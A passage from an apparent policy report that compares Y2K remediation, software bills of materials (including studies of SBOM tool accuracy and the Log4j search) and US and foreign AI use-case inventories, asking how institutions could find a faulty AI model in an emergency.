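| Australian federal government | A$544 million | Official estimate, in Quiggin |
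| Australia, whole economy | A$12 billion | Estimate in Quiggin |
| World | $300–500 billion | Thomas |

The first two rows may overlap, because the Defense Department could have drawn on emergency money. IDC is a market research company that sells data to the technology industry, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. Thomas, who had sold Y2K services, warns that the world total is "not well evidenced". The total is close to some early forecasts. In 1996, computer experts told The Independent that repairs could cost up to £400 billion worldwide.

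Estimates of the American cost differ widely. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years after the event, Quiggin puts it at hundreds of billions of dollars, many times IDC's figure for 1999. Several years of spending before 1999 would explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that there was no agreement on what to count. Many companies replaced old systems instead of repairing them and added new features at the same time, so part of the spending went on ordinary improvements. Quiggin suspects that the Australian total is also too high, because the federal government worked more systematically than most organisations but accounted for less than a twentieth of the total.

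None of these totals separates embedded systems from ordinary computers, or the cost of finding systems from the cost of repairing and testing them. Inventory work was probably a modest share. If testing took nearly half of the effort, as experts had expected, the rest also had to cover repairs, management and contingency planning.

### Whether the work was necessary

The argument that most of the Y2K spending was unnecessary relies on companies and countries that did little to prepare. Anderson noticed in the late 1990s that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, did nothing, and wrote that "they could not both be right". Italy's official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999, and a British taskforce advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany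 for five weeks around the new year. Neither country had serious trouble. The Australian Treasury had been puzzled that anyone rated Germany as high risk, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

Few of America's 23 million small businesses reported failures either, although many had made little preparation. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have waited for systems to fail and fixed them then, doing advance work only on the few that had to run continuously. He thinks managers rejected this policy because they would get little credit for the savings and a lot of blame for any failure. If they recommended checking everything and nothing happened, they could say the checks had worked.

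Thomas replies that little happened because people had repaired thousands of faults. Britain's Ministry of Defence found one that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. BP Exploration told its consultants that an error it found on its oil platforms justified its entire Y2K programme. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have caused ships to lose their steering.

He also argues that late starters benefited because suppliers had already corrected their products and programmers had better tools. In 1996, repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code. Forecasters expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998, but it fell to a few cents as automated tools improved.

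Quiggin has two answers to this. First, if the danger lay in huge numbers of devices that each needed their own check, other countries' checks should not have helped Italy much. Second, if waiting for others did work, Australia could have waited too. The first answer is strong against the more alarming accounts of embedded chips, but weaker for standard products, because a manufacturer that corrects a scanner can send the same patch to every customer, as Cambridge found. As for the second, not everyone could have waited, because somebody had to pay for the first tools and patches.

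Italy is also a poor example of a country that did nothing. IDC's estimates come to about $97 of spending per telephone line there in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States. This suggests that Italy spent about half as much for its size, though the estimates are uncertain and telephone lines are a crude measure of how much computing a country has.

The comparison across countries and firms shows that much of the checking of small firms and ordinary office equipment was unnecessary. It can't show what would have happened if large banks, tax offices and air traffic authorities had left their custom software unrepaired, because none of the countries compared is known to have done that. Quiggin himself would have repaired the most critical systems.

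Fixing on failure also requires someone to notice the failure. A wrong date on a bus ticket machine is easy to spot, but Sheffield's program produced believable results for almost five months while two people outside the laboratory were reporting that something was wrong. The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* reported at the time that no other British hospital used the software for this purpose, so the laboratory could not have relied on another hospital's repair.

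Governments did little to settle the argument. Quiggin points out that the Australian government accounted for its programme in a 17-page report with no cost-benefit analysis. In his later retrospective, he found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question and thought hardly anyone had changed their mind.

### What lasted

The chair of the President's Council said no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K. Afterwards, many agencies told GAO that their new inventories were valuable. The Environmental Protection Agency could see for the first time which hardware, software and licences each of its offices had. The housing department had a record of how its systems connected to each other and to outside partners, and had already used it for several other projects.

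GAO also reported better configuration management, which means controlling and recording every change to a system's hardware, software and documentation. The State Department now had boards to approve changes and a system for recording versions. These accounts came from the agencies, and GAO did not check them.

British departments all had inventories of their electronic systems too. One region of the customs service used what it had learned to cut its local administrative systems by almost 60%. But the UK Government acknowledged in its report that the work had also exposed weaknesses in how departments identified unapproved software and monitored its installation. An inventory that was complete in January 2000 could therefore go out of date as soon as somebody installed a new program.

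GAO wrote its review eight months into 2000, too early to know whether agencies would keep their inventories up to date. The pressure to do so was already fading. The Senate's special committee on Y2K disbanded on 29 February 2000, and Quiggin notes that within months organisations closed programmes they had planned to run for years. The Pentagon's DIST database had decayed when few people trusted or used it, and the new inventories probably faced a similar risk once nobody was demanding weekly updates.

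Institutions also needed a lasting record of their repairs, because repairs that used windowing were temporary. In Thomas's example, a program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It works until 31 December 2019, and the next day it reads the year as 1920. Two programs with different windows can disagree even earlier. If one records a contract that ends in 2025 as "25" and sends it to a program with this window, the second program will read the end date as 1925. Thomas warned in 2017 that nobody knew how many of these repairs were still in use.

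### How a search for AI models would differ

Y2K searchers knew what fault they were looking for and could often test for it by setting a clock forward. A faulty AI model might misbehave so rarely that an institution could test it for a week and see nothing wrong. The institution would usually have to search for the model itself, so its task is difficult when a supplier has renamed the model or built it into another product.

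The searchers also knew the date years in advance. They could raise money, stop most changes to their systems and put staff on duty that night. With an AI model, the search begins when someone discovers the fault, and by then the model may have been producing bad results for months. Sheffield's laboratory faced this situation in May 2000, and it could find the affected women only because it had kept their records.

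Most Y2K equipment stayed where it was. A lift controller listed in 1998 was very likely in the same lift shaft in 1999. By contrast, a hosted AI model can change overnight under the same name, an agent can finish its task and disappear, and anyone can copy an open-weight model by downloading it. Even with equipment that stayed put, National Research Council researchers found it hard to establish where an Air Force system began and ended, who used it, and for what.

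In other ways, the Y2K search was harder. Almost any program or chip could have had a date fault, so institutions had to consider nearly everything they owned. An institution looking for one AI model can ignore most of its equipment, if suppliers correctly report what their products contain. Y2K searchers also often had to walk around a site and open machines, whereas an IT department can search its computers remotely for a file of model weights.

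Repairs also took longer because programmers had to correct thousands of different programs, often without good documentation, while other institutions were trying to hire the same people. A provider can withdraw a hosted AI model centrally, but each customer then has to find a replacement.

Every exact copy of a faulty AI model has the same fault, so when one user finds it, everyone else who runs the model can be warned. Date faults were sometimes shared in the same way. On 31 December 1996, the control system at an aluminium plant subtracted the day of the year, 366, from 366, got zero and shut the plant down, which damaged equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the shutdown and switched to manual control before their own system reached the same calculation.

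## Software ingredient lists: tests of accuracy and use in emergencies

The two aluminium plants ran the same software, and such sharing has since become normal. Programmers now build most products partly from ready-made components, many of them free, so one fault can appear in thousands of products from unconnected suppliers. An institution with a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each product should be able to find the faulty component by searching those files instead of writing to every supplier.

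### How an SBOM works

Programmers call a component that their program needs a dependency. They choose the direct dependencies themselves, while the indirect ones come along because some other component needs them. Take a program whose developers test it with Istanbul, a tool that measures how much of the code their tests have covered. Istanbul needs escodegen, and escodegen needs source-map:

```
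the program
└── istanbul 0.4.3
    └── escodegen 1.8.1
        └── source-map 0.2.0
```

Suppose someone finds a dangerous fault in source-map 0.2.0. The developers may never have heard of source-map, and a list of direct dependencies would show only Istanbul. A complete SBOM lists all three components and how they depend on each other, so the developers can see that source-map came in through Istanbul. Real dependency trees are much bigger. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) examined the JavaScript project js-framework-benchmark, which has 7,179 dependencies.

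Each entry needs an identifier that a computer can match. One common kind is the package URL. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of an SBOM for a face-recognition program that identifies one component as pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3. This gives the component's source (PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages), name and version. Another naming scheme is Common Platform Enumeration (CPE).

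Known flaws have identifiers too, called CVE numbers. Flaw databases list the component versions each flaw affects. A program called a vulnerability scanner compares every entry in the SBOM with these databases and reports the matches.

Most SBOMs use one of two file formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from OWASP, a software security foundation. Both now have extensions for AI models and datasets. They hold similar information but arrange it differently. For example, SPDX lists the main program alongside its components, while CycloneDX describes it in a separate section.

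### Where the tools look

Few people write SBOMs by hand. *TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, sorts the tools that generate them by what they examine: package metadata, source code or the binary, the compiled file that a customer installs.

Package metadata is the easiest to read. Most programmers download components with a package manager, which works from a project file that lists the direct dependencies, often with a range of acceptable versions, such as 1.2.1 to 1.5.3. Many package managers then write a lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. A tool that reads a good lock file has little left to work out, but it will miss anything installed without the package manager, such as a library someone copied into the project by hand. According to *Software Dark Matter* (2026), many popular container images, which bundle a program with the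 files it needs to run, include manually installed software that common SBOM generators miss.

A tool that reads source code can find components that nobody declared, because the code has to mention them to use them. But the name in the code can differ from the name of the package. For example, Python programmers install opencv-python but import it as cv2. The code also seldom gives a version number, and customers of commercial software usually don't have the source code.

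Customers do have the binary, so they can examine it without the supplier's help. The tool searches the compiled file for names, version numbers and other text left by the components. It can miss a component that left no recognisable text.

None of the three methods would reveal much about a hosted AI model, because the model is not in the product. At best, a tool would find the small library that sends requests to the provider, and perhaps a model name in the source code.

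### Running several tools on the same software

Wang and colleagues ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 popular open-source projects written in C or C++, Java and Python. For each pair of tools, they divided the number of matching packages by the length of the longer list. Agreement averaged 7.8% for C and C++, 10.1% for Python and 12.8% for Java. ScanCode did badly enough to lower the averages, but excluding it raises the Java figure only to about 16%.

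To measure the tools' accuracy as well as their agreement, the researchers also worked out the contents of 100 Python projects themselves. They identified 660 packages by combining the projects' metadata with the import statements in the code, and two of them checked every entry. The best tool, gh-sbom, found 58.5% of the packages on average, but it produced usable lists for only 36 of the 100 projects. Another tool, cdxgen, found 43%, and Syft found 12%. About three-quarters of the 660 packages had no stated version, so even if a tool found them, a searcher could not have learned from its list whether they were the faulty version.

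The researchers repeated the comparison a year later, in October 2025, with newer versions of the tools, and found that agreement between tools was no better. The researchers also compared each tool's new version with its old one. On average, the two versions agreed on only about half of the packages, but this ranged from about 3% to 97% across tools. Depending on the tool, an institution that updates its scanner could therefore see much of its inventory change even if its software has stayed the same.

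Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, got a different result. They gave two tools, Syft and Trivy, the lock files of projects written in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. The tools' lists matched each other and the lock files exactly.

The result shows only that the tools can read a lock file correctly, because the lock files were both the tools' input and the standard for judging their output. The test did not check whether a lock file covers everything in the product. Only 741 of the 2,414 projects had a lock file in the main folder. The researchers could generate lock files for 96% of the Rust projects that lacked one, but for only 19% of the Python projects. They also left out JavaScript, because both tools produced empty lists from its standard lock file.

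Prado and colleagues tested newer versions of Syft and Trivy, together with cdxgen, on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They generated a fresh lock file for each project and measured how many of its packages each tool listed. They then removed the lock files and ran the tools again.

| Tool | JavaScript, with lock files | Rust, with lock files | JavaScript, without | Rust, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
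| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | Nearly complete if installation succeeds | 3.2% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | Empty list | Empty list |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | Empty list | Empty list |

Most of the gap in the JavaScript results comes from packages that programmers use only for development and testing. In js-framework-benchmark, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needs and none of the 4,930 development packages. Leaving out development packages is reasonable if the searcher wants to know what is running in a product, although attackers have also targeted them. But Syft did list them in projects that used other package managers.

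Trivy was meant to leave out development packages but did not remove all of them. In a desktop music player that contained the Istanbul chain, it removed escodegen but kept source-map, which it listed as if the player used it directly. Someone searching the list for source-map would have found it but then looked in the wrong part of the program. Trivy also found only about 84% of Rust packages, although Zhou and colleagues had measured 100% with a slightly older version.

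Empty lists are more dangerous than partial ones. When a project had no lock file, Syft and Trivy produced an SBOM with no components and gave no warning. Someone searching SBOMs in an emergency could not tell that file from one for a product with no dependencies, and would move on to the next product.

Even when the tools found the same component, they sometimes listed it under different names or versions. One project used a modified version of a well-known package, react-dom, under the original's name. Syft listed the modified package's real name, while cdxgen and Trivy listed react-dom. For another component, Trivy gave the version as 0.1.3, cdxgen gave a 40-character code and Syft gave a web address. A search for an exact match would find only one of the three. None of the tools filled in the supplier's name, which the US government has included in its minimum contents for an SBOM since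 2021.

These results suggest that the tools work well when they have a complete lock file in a format they handle properly, and badly otherwise. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites an evaluation in which no tool was complete and accurate across a varied set of projects. An institution that receives an SBOM from a supplier usually can't easily tell how good the tool's input was. All three studies used popular open-source projects, so results for commercial products could be better or worse.

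### From components to flaws

Differences between tools also affect the search for flaws. *Software Dark Matter* cites an earlier comparison by Imtiaz and colleagues, who ran nine tools on one application. The tools reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies, partly because they find components in different ways and partly because they use different flaw databases.

Scanners can raise many false alarms even when the lists are accurate. Zhou and colleagues ran two scanners on 16 projects whose lists were known to match the lock files, then checked every warning against the source code. Of 113 warnings, 9 were real, and 12 of the 16 projects had no real flaws. In most false alarms, the project contained the component but never ran the faulty part of it. Tracing which functions each program called removed 62% of the false alarms.

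These warnings were correct for someone who only wants to know where a component is, because the component was there. But staff deciding what to fix first would have had to read the code behind 113 warnings to find 9 problems, and they may start ignoring the warnings. When a flaw does not affect their product, suppliers can help by saying so in a machine-readable format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), though they still have to analyze the flaw to know this.

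### The search for Log4j

The largest emergency search for a software component began in December 2021. The component was Log4j, which is free and records what a Java program is doing. Programmers had built it into thousands of other packages. A flaw in Log4j let an attacker take control of a computer with very little effort. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j. Someone else made it public on 9 December, before a fix was generally available. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it.

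The main account of the search is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board, a US government panel set up to study major cyber incidents, gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. It found that the search was slow partly because Log4j had no "customer list". Anyone could download it, so its developers did not know who used it or which products contained it.

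Institutions began by scanning their own systems, but common scanners often missed Log4j because it sat inside other components. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and outside volunteers wrote tools to look for it. Institutions depended on vendors to work out whether the products they had bought contained Log4j and to supply a fix. On 13 December, CISA opened a public list of affected products, and researchers and vendors contributed to it. Israel's cyber agency combined scans from inside and outside its networks with a central database of system configurations and data from internet providers.

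While waiting for fixes, some security teams deleted the file containing the faulty code, blocked suspicious traffic or took machines off the network. CISA gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. Researchers soon found more flaws in Log4j, so teams that had just updated had to consider updating again.

One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 staff hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability, which is about 18 people working for a year. The Board did not separate the hours spent finding vulnerable software from those spent fixing it. The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j and had staff and procedures ready, but the Board found that few could respond this way.

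SBOMs contributed almost nothing to finding vulnerable copies of Log4j. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used one for this purpose. It blamed inconsistent descriptions of the fields, missing version numbers and a lack of automatic ways to read the lists. This is good evidence about SBOMs as they were in 2021, when the US government had only just published minimum requirements for their contents, but weaker evidence about what a complete set could have done.

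Many organisations had still not fully updated Log4j when the Board published its report in July 2022, seven months after the flaw became public. The Board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer", which is plausible because Log4j's developers cannot contact its users.

The Board also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. As with Y2K, it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the work done in response. Many organisations did not record attacks that used Log4j.

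### What the law requires

The US government has become less demanding of its suppliers since then. In 2022 it told federal agencies to obtain signed statements from software producers that they followed official guidance on secure development. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew that requirement on 23 January 2026. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, by OMB director Vought (2026), leaves each agency head responsible for the security of the software and hardware on the agency's network. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that Vought called the old rules "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes".

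The rules on SBOMs changed less. Agencies could already ask for them under the 2022 rules but did not have to, and the same is true now. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB rescinds the common form secure software attestation requirement* (2026), an agency may require in a contract that the supplier provide a current SBOM on request. If the supplier runs a cloud service, the agency should ask for an SBOM of the live system, not just a test version. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software.

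This means customers might start asking vendors only after an emergency has begun, which Friedman and Leiserson want to avoid.

The European Union has gone further. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, makes software bills of materials (SBOMs) mandatory from December 2027 for software products sold in the EU. From September 2026, manufacturers must also report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. But the Act requires an SBOM to cover only a product's top-level dependencies, and a list that stopped there would miss Log4j wherever it sat inside another component. Manufacturers also don't have to publish the list.

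Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers seeking approval for a medical device that can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials (SBOM) that includes commercial and open-source components. Manufacturers submit this list to the regulator, so a hospital that wants to search its own pumps and scanners still needs to get a copy from the manufacturer.

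### Whether recipients use the lists

There is much more evidence about how people make SBOMs than about what recipients do with them. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing or planning an SBOM strategy. That figure includes organisations that were only planning one, and an organisation can have a strategy for producing SBOMs without reading anyone else's.

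More of the available software is also designed to produce lists than to use them. Prado and colleagues cite a study of SBOM tools in which 64% could generate a list, more than offered any other function. The Board's interviews are still the most direct evidence about the use of these lists in an emergency, but they are more than four years old. Many recipients probably file the lists away without using them, because reading them takes extra software and checking the resulting warnings takes skilled staff.

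### The rush to patch in 2026

Institutions faced a new test in the autumn of 2026, when AI tools helped to find serious flaws in widely used software. In October, security agencies urged organisations to update PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the work on PHP and the limited outages and delays it caused. In November, a start-up called Calif used AI to help find a flaw in Java, and US authorities told organisations on 17 November to install the fix.

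An internal National Security Agency (NSA) network for classified information went down the same day. The agency said this happened during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had not come back up after staff patched the PHP flaws. Several large companies also had outages that month, but the government said it had no sign of a connection between them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own.

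These accounts do not show whether the NSA or anyone else had a complete list of where PHP was running. The NSA's trouble began after its staff had found the systems, so a list of locations alone would not have prevented it. The staff also needed to know what each system depended on and whether it would restart.

Many SBOMs would also have lacked information needed to assess the flaws. A project's lock file lists the libraries that a PHP program uses, but it usually doesn't record which version of PHP itself is installed on the server. To find the version, an institution needs a list of the software on the live system, like the one OMB wants agencies to request from cloud providers.

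Searchers may also have less time than they did in 2021. Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it fixes, which lets them attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch. Attackers could already do this quickly. The Board cites a 2022 case in which they worked out the flaws behind updates from the software company VMware within 48 hours.

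## Audits and surveys of the AI inventories institutions keep

An AI inventory records how an institution uses AI, unlike an SBOM, which describes a product. The most closely examined inventories belong to US federal agencies. President Trump ordered them in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later.

Each entry describes a "use case" (the specific scenario in which an agency uses AI) rather than a deployment, so a single entry can cover a chatbot in forty offices or a system that relies on several models.

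### The first federal lists

In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited the fiscal year 2022 AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty agencies had listed a total of 1,241 uses of AI, of which about 200 were in operation. The other three reported none.

Five of the 20 lists were complete, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. Thirteen agencies left out required details, such as the responsible office or a contact person. Nine listed a total of 277 research projects that the instructions excluded. The State Department and the Department of Homeland Security each listed things that were not AI, and State later removed 15 of them. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave "FDA approved" as the stage of some projects because none of the options on the form fitted.

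GAO mainly compared the entries with the instructions and looked for blanks and duplicates. It did not search the agencies for unlisted AI, so the audit is good evidence about whether the entries are accurate but weak evidence about whether the inventories are complete.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) was one of the three agencies that reported no AI. That report was probably wrong, because the agency had deployed a machine-learning tool in 2021 to fight fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. It had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024 but published no list until March 2026, two months after that year's deadline. Its officials told GAO they could not work out why it had not published one sooner, because staff had left and records were missing. The published list had seven uses, all in early development, according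 to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026).

DHS had left out much more. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general found 66 AI uses initially missing from its mandatory reports, including the facial recognition system of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). GAO has since found the required information in DHS's January 2026 inventory, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

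### Why the counts are hard to compare

At 11 agencies that GAO reviewed, reported uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Reported uses of all kinds of AI rose from 571 to 1,110. Some of the growth was in planned uses, since 159 of the 282 generative uses had not moved past acquisition or development.

Federal agencies' 2025 AI inventories list 3,611 uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives an increase of nearly 70%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. GovExec's lower 2024 total may come from an earlier version of that year's list. GovExec also counted 56 agencies, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026)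 found individual uses from 41. The other 15 may have reported only common commercial products, or no AI at all.

The number of AI uses an agency lists can be a poor measure of how much AI it uses. NASA listed 390 uses for fiscal year 2022, 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the 2025 increase did not reflect a major change in the agency's use of AI. NASA had started to include research projects that it had previously left out. It accounted for more than a quarter of the government's reported growth that year.

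Tracking a single AI use over time is also difficult. Every entry should have a permanent identifier, but some agencies don't maintain them, so Brookings had to match entries by agency and name. It could match just over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 lists. If an agency renames a system without keeping its identifier, the lists appear to show one system ending and another starting.

The counts leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which are exempt. Other agencies can omit AI in national security systems and most basic research. The Defense Department keeps its own count and told GAO that it had 378 uses as of February 2026. That is surprisingly few for such a large organisation, and fewer than the 447 listed by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Defense Department may group its systems into fewer entries, as it did when it counted a whole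 C-17 aircraft as one system, or it may not have found them all. In 2022 GAO criticised it for having no high-level plan to build a comprehensive AI inventory.

### What the reporting form leaves out

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) contains the form for the 2025 lists. OMB told agencies to include AI embedded in other systems and AI that contractors run for them, and to include a use if in doubt. An agency that followed these instructions would list many of the relevant uses, but the form lacks fields for much of the information that someone searching for a faulty model would need.

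| What a searcher needs | What the 2025 form has |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Fields for the problem, expected benefits and outputs |
| Supplier | Vendor's name, if applicable |
| Product | Name of the system, if it has a security authorisation |
| Model | No field |
| Version | No field |
| Where it runs | Bureau or component only |
| Whom to call | Email address, which the public version can replace with a general one |

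Some agencies do name the model in a free-text answer. A searcher then has to read the descriptions, and will find the model only where the writer chose to mention it.

OMB also lets agencies report 20 common kinds of commercial AI use in bulk, such as writing first drafts, generating code, sorting email and using AI tools in word processors, because it considers separate entries for all of them impractical. An agency can list such a use once even if many offices have it. A regulator probably doesn't need a separate entry for each office that drafts memos with AI, but in an emergency these would be some of the most widespread deployments to track down. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

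All the entries on the US International Trade Commission's list are for such products. Its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists "M365 Copilot" for drafting documents, with 1–100 licences or users. The commission updated the page on 15 January 2026, eight days after Microsoft was due to start switching on Claude by default for most commercial customers of that product. Readers could not tell from the entry whether the commission's copies used Claude.

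Agencies also leave many of the existing fields blank. They must give extra information about "high-impact" uses, where AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required details about how the agency was managing the risks.

### Searching the lists for one model

When the Trump administration ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, FedScoop searched the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies for Claude and found Claude or Anthropic named in about half of them (*NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*).

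Some entries were useful because they named the underlying model. NASA listed Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the model behind two chatbots, one at Goddard Space Flight Center and one planned for Langley Research Center. Veterans Affairs recorded that its cybersecurity centre used an Andesite AI product that ran Claude Sonnet through Amazon's Bedrock service. That entry shows the supply chain from product to model, but not the model's version.

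The Treasury's published AI inventory did not mention Claude, although a spokesman told FedScoop that roughly 100 of the department's engineers had been using Anthropic's products to write code. The omission may not have broken any rule, because generating code is one of the uses agencies can report in bulk. The Treasury evidently knew about the engineers, so its internal records may have been more complete than the inventory it published.

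GovExec found Claude 25 times in the whole federal inventory. Another 102 uses ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot, and some Copilot products can use Claude. HHS lists more than 15 uses supplied by the data company Palantir, according to FedScoop, and Anthropic offers its models through Palantir too. The inventory therefore has 25 entries that definitely involve Claude and well over 100 that might, and it omits any uses that agencies never reported.

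Agencies can also remove past uses from their public lists. The Office of Personnel Management took Claude off its list after the order and added Grok and Codex, according to CDO Magazine's *US Office of Personnel Management Updates AI Inventory* (2026). OMB asks agencies to report a retired use for one more year and then lets them drop it. Anyone who later finds a fault in the model will need an old copy of the list to see which agencies used it.

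Searching by supplier works somewhat better. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, an unofficial copy of the agencies' data, shows what they entered as the vendor for their 445 high-impact uses. NEC, for example, is a Japanese company whose algorithms help border officers check travellers' identities. Its name appears in nine DHS entries from four parts of the department, including the border agency's Mobile Fortify and ICE's use of the same tool. If someone found a fault in NEC's software, a search would quickly give them a list of people to call.

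Agencies wrote NEC's name in five different ways, including "NEC (algorithm only)" and a full sentence explaining that ICE reaches NEC's software through the border agency. A search for exactly "NEC" would find five of the nine entries. None of the supplier fields includes a version.

The supplier's name is also blank for 330 of the 445 uses. Some of those systems may have no outside supplier, but a reader can't tell them from systems whose supplier was left out. Some of the other 115 entries don't identify a supplier either. The Federal Bureau of Investigation entered "AI Service Provider" for three licence-plate readers and a translation tool, and one energy laboratory listed its vendor as Python, which is a programming language.

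### What auditors found inside the tax agency

The most detailed audit of a single inventory is GAO's March 2026 report on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's internal list included 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from the 10 it had reported in August 2022.

By August 2022, the IRS had started at least 43 other AI uses that it did not add to its internal list until 2023 or later. The first list therefore covered at most 10 of 53 uses, less than a fifth. This figure is rough, because the government's definition of AI changed over the period and the agency could legitimately have left some of the 43 off a public list. But this is one of the few cases where anyone can compare an AI inventory with what the institution later learned it had.

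The IRS requires staff to add an AI use to its inventory as soon as managers approve resources for it, but this often took months, and for 11 uses it took a year or more. The agency began work on a system for spotting possible insider threats in November 2022 and listed it in June 2025.

GAO found quality problems in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth did not show whether the system was active or what stage it had reached. One entry described a model for choosing tax returns to audit. Staff had built it for research, and two other business units now also used it to choose returns. IRS officials defended the single entry because all three uses had a similar goal. In an emergency, three separate entries would be more useful, since each unit would need to know that the model had stopped and decide how to carry on without it.

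Some AI was missing from the list altogether. The IRS pays ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, but the officials in charge of the contract did not know that ID.me used AI. The Social Security Administration's own 2025 list includes an ID.me identity-checking service. If agencies compared the suppliers on their lists, an agency that had spotted the AI in a product could alert the others.

The IRS's criminal investigators had also left out several tools that gather information online. They said the earlier federal instructions were unclear about commercial AI, and that listing the tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory and a separate, more detailed list for sensitive systems. This would avoid the Pentagon's mistake of classifying all of DIST.

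The IRS could search its contracts for AI it doesn't know about, but as of May 2025 it had not examined thousands of contract documents. Procurement officials pointed out that contracts often describe the result the agency wants without mentioning the technology, but a colleague who had tried keyword searches thought they were feasible. The IRS had also bought contract-management software that uses AI to search the full text of documents. The software was in the AI inventory, but procurement officials had no plans to use it to look for other AI.

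Staff cuts made the IRS inventory harder to maintain. In early 2025, the agency suspended its quality reviews because it no longer had enough people to do them. It also accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, reasoning that a partial entry was better than none. That was a sensible choice for an agency that wanted to find its AI, since someone can ask the listed contact for the missing details.

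GAO found the missing uses by reading documents and interviewing officials. Its findings prove the list had gaps but don't show what share of the agency's AI was still missing in 2025.

Agencies have also struggled to track AI they don't own. In 2021, GAO found that most federal agencies with law enforcement officers did not keep track of the outside facial recognition systems their staff used. By November 2023, 10 of the 13 agencies GAO had told to track these systems were doing so. Some 2025 inventory entries record the use of outside systems. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives lists Palantir and the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, and notes that it accesses both through state or local systems.

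### Registers in China, the EU and Britain

China's register comes closer to recording where models are used. A company must file a generative AI model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. If an application calls a model that another company has already filed, the application's owner goes through a simpler registration and must show users the model's name and filing number. Someone looking for applications that use a faulty model could then search for its filing number.

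By the end of 2024, the regulator had announced 302 filed services and 105 registered applications. Building an application on an existing model is much easier than training a new one, so there should be far more applications than models. The low number of registered applications suggests that most were not yet in the register. The rules also don't apply to AI that a company uses only internally.

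The EU's AI Act creates a database of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Suppliers must enter the product's name and purpose, but they don't have to name another company's model inside it. Public authorities must register their own use of these systems, so the database should show some of the places where a product is used. Systems for policing and migration go into a section that the public can't see. The duty to register was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027.

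British government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about them. Unlike the American form, the template has fields for the model's name and version. However, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, so a search of them would have covered very few tools.

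### Banks and their suppliers

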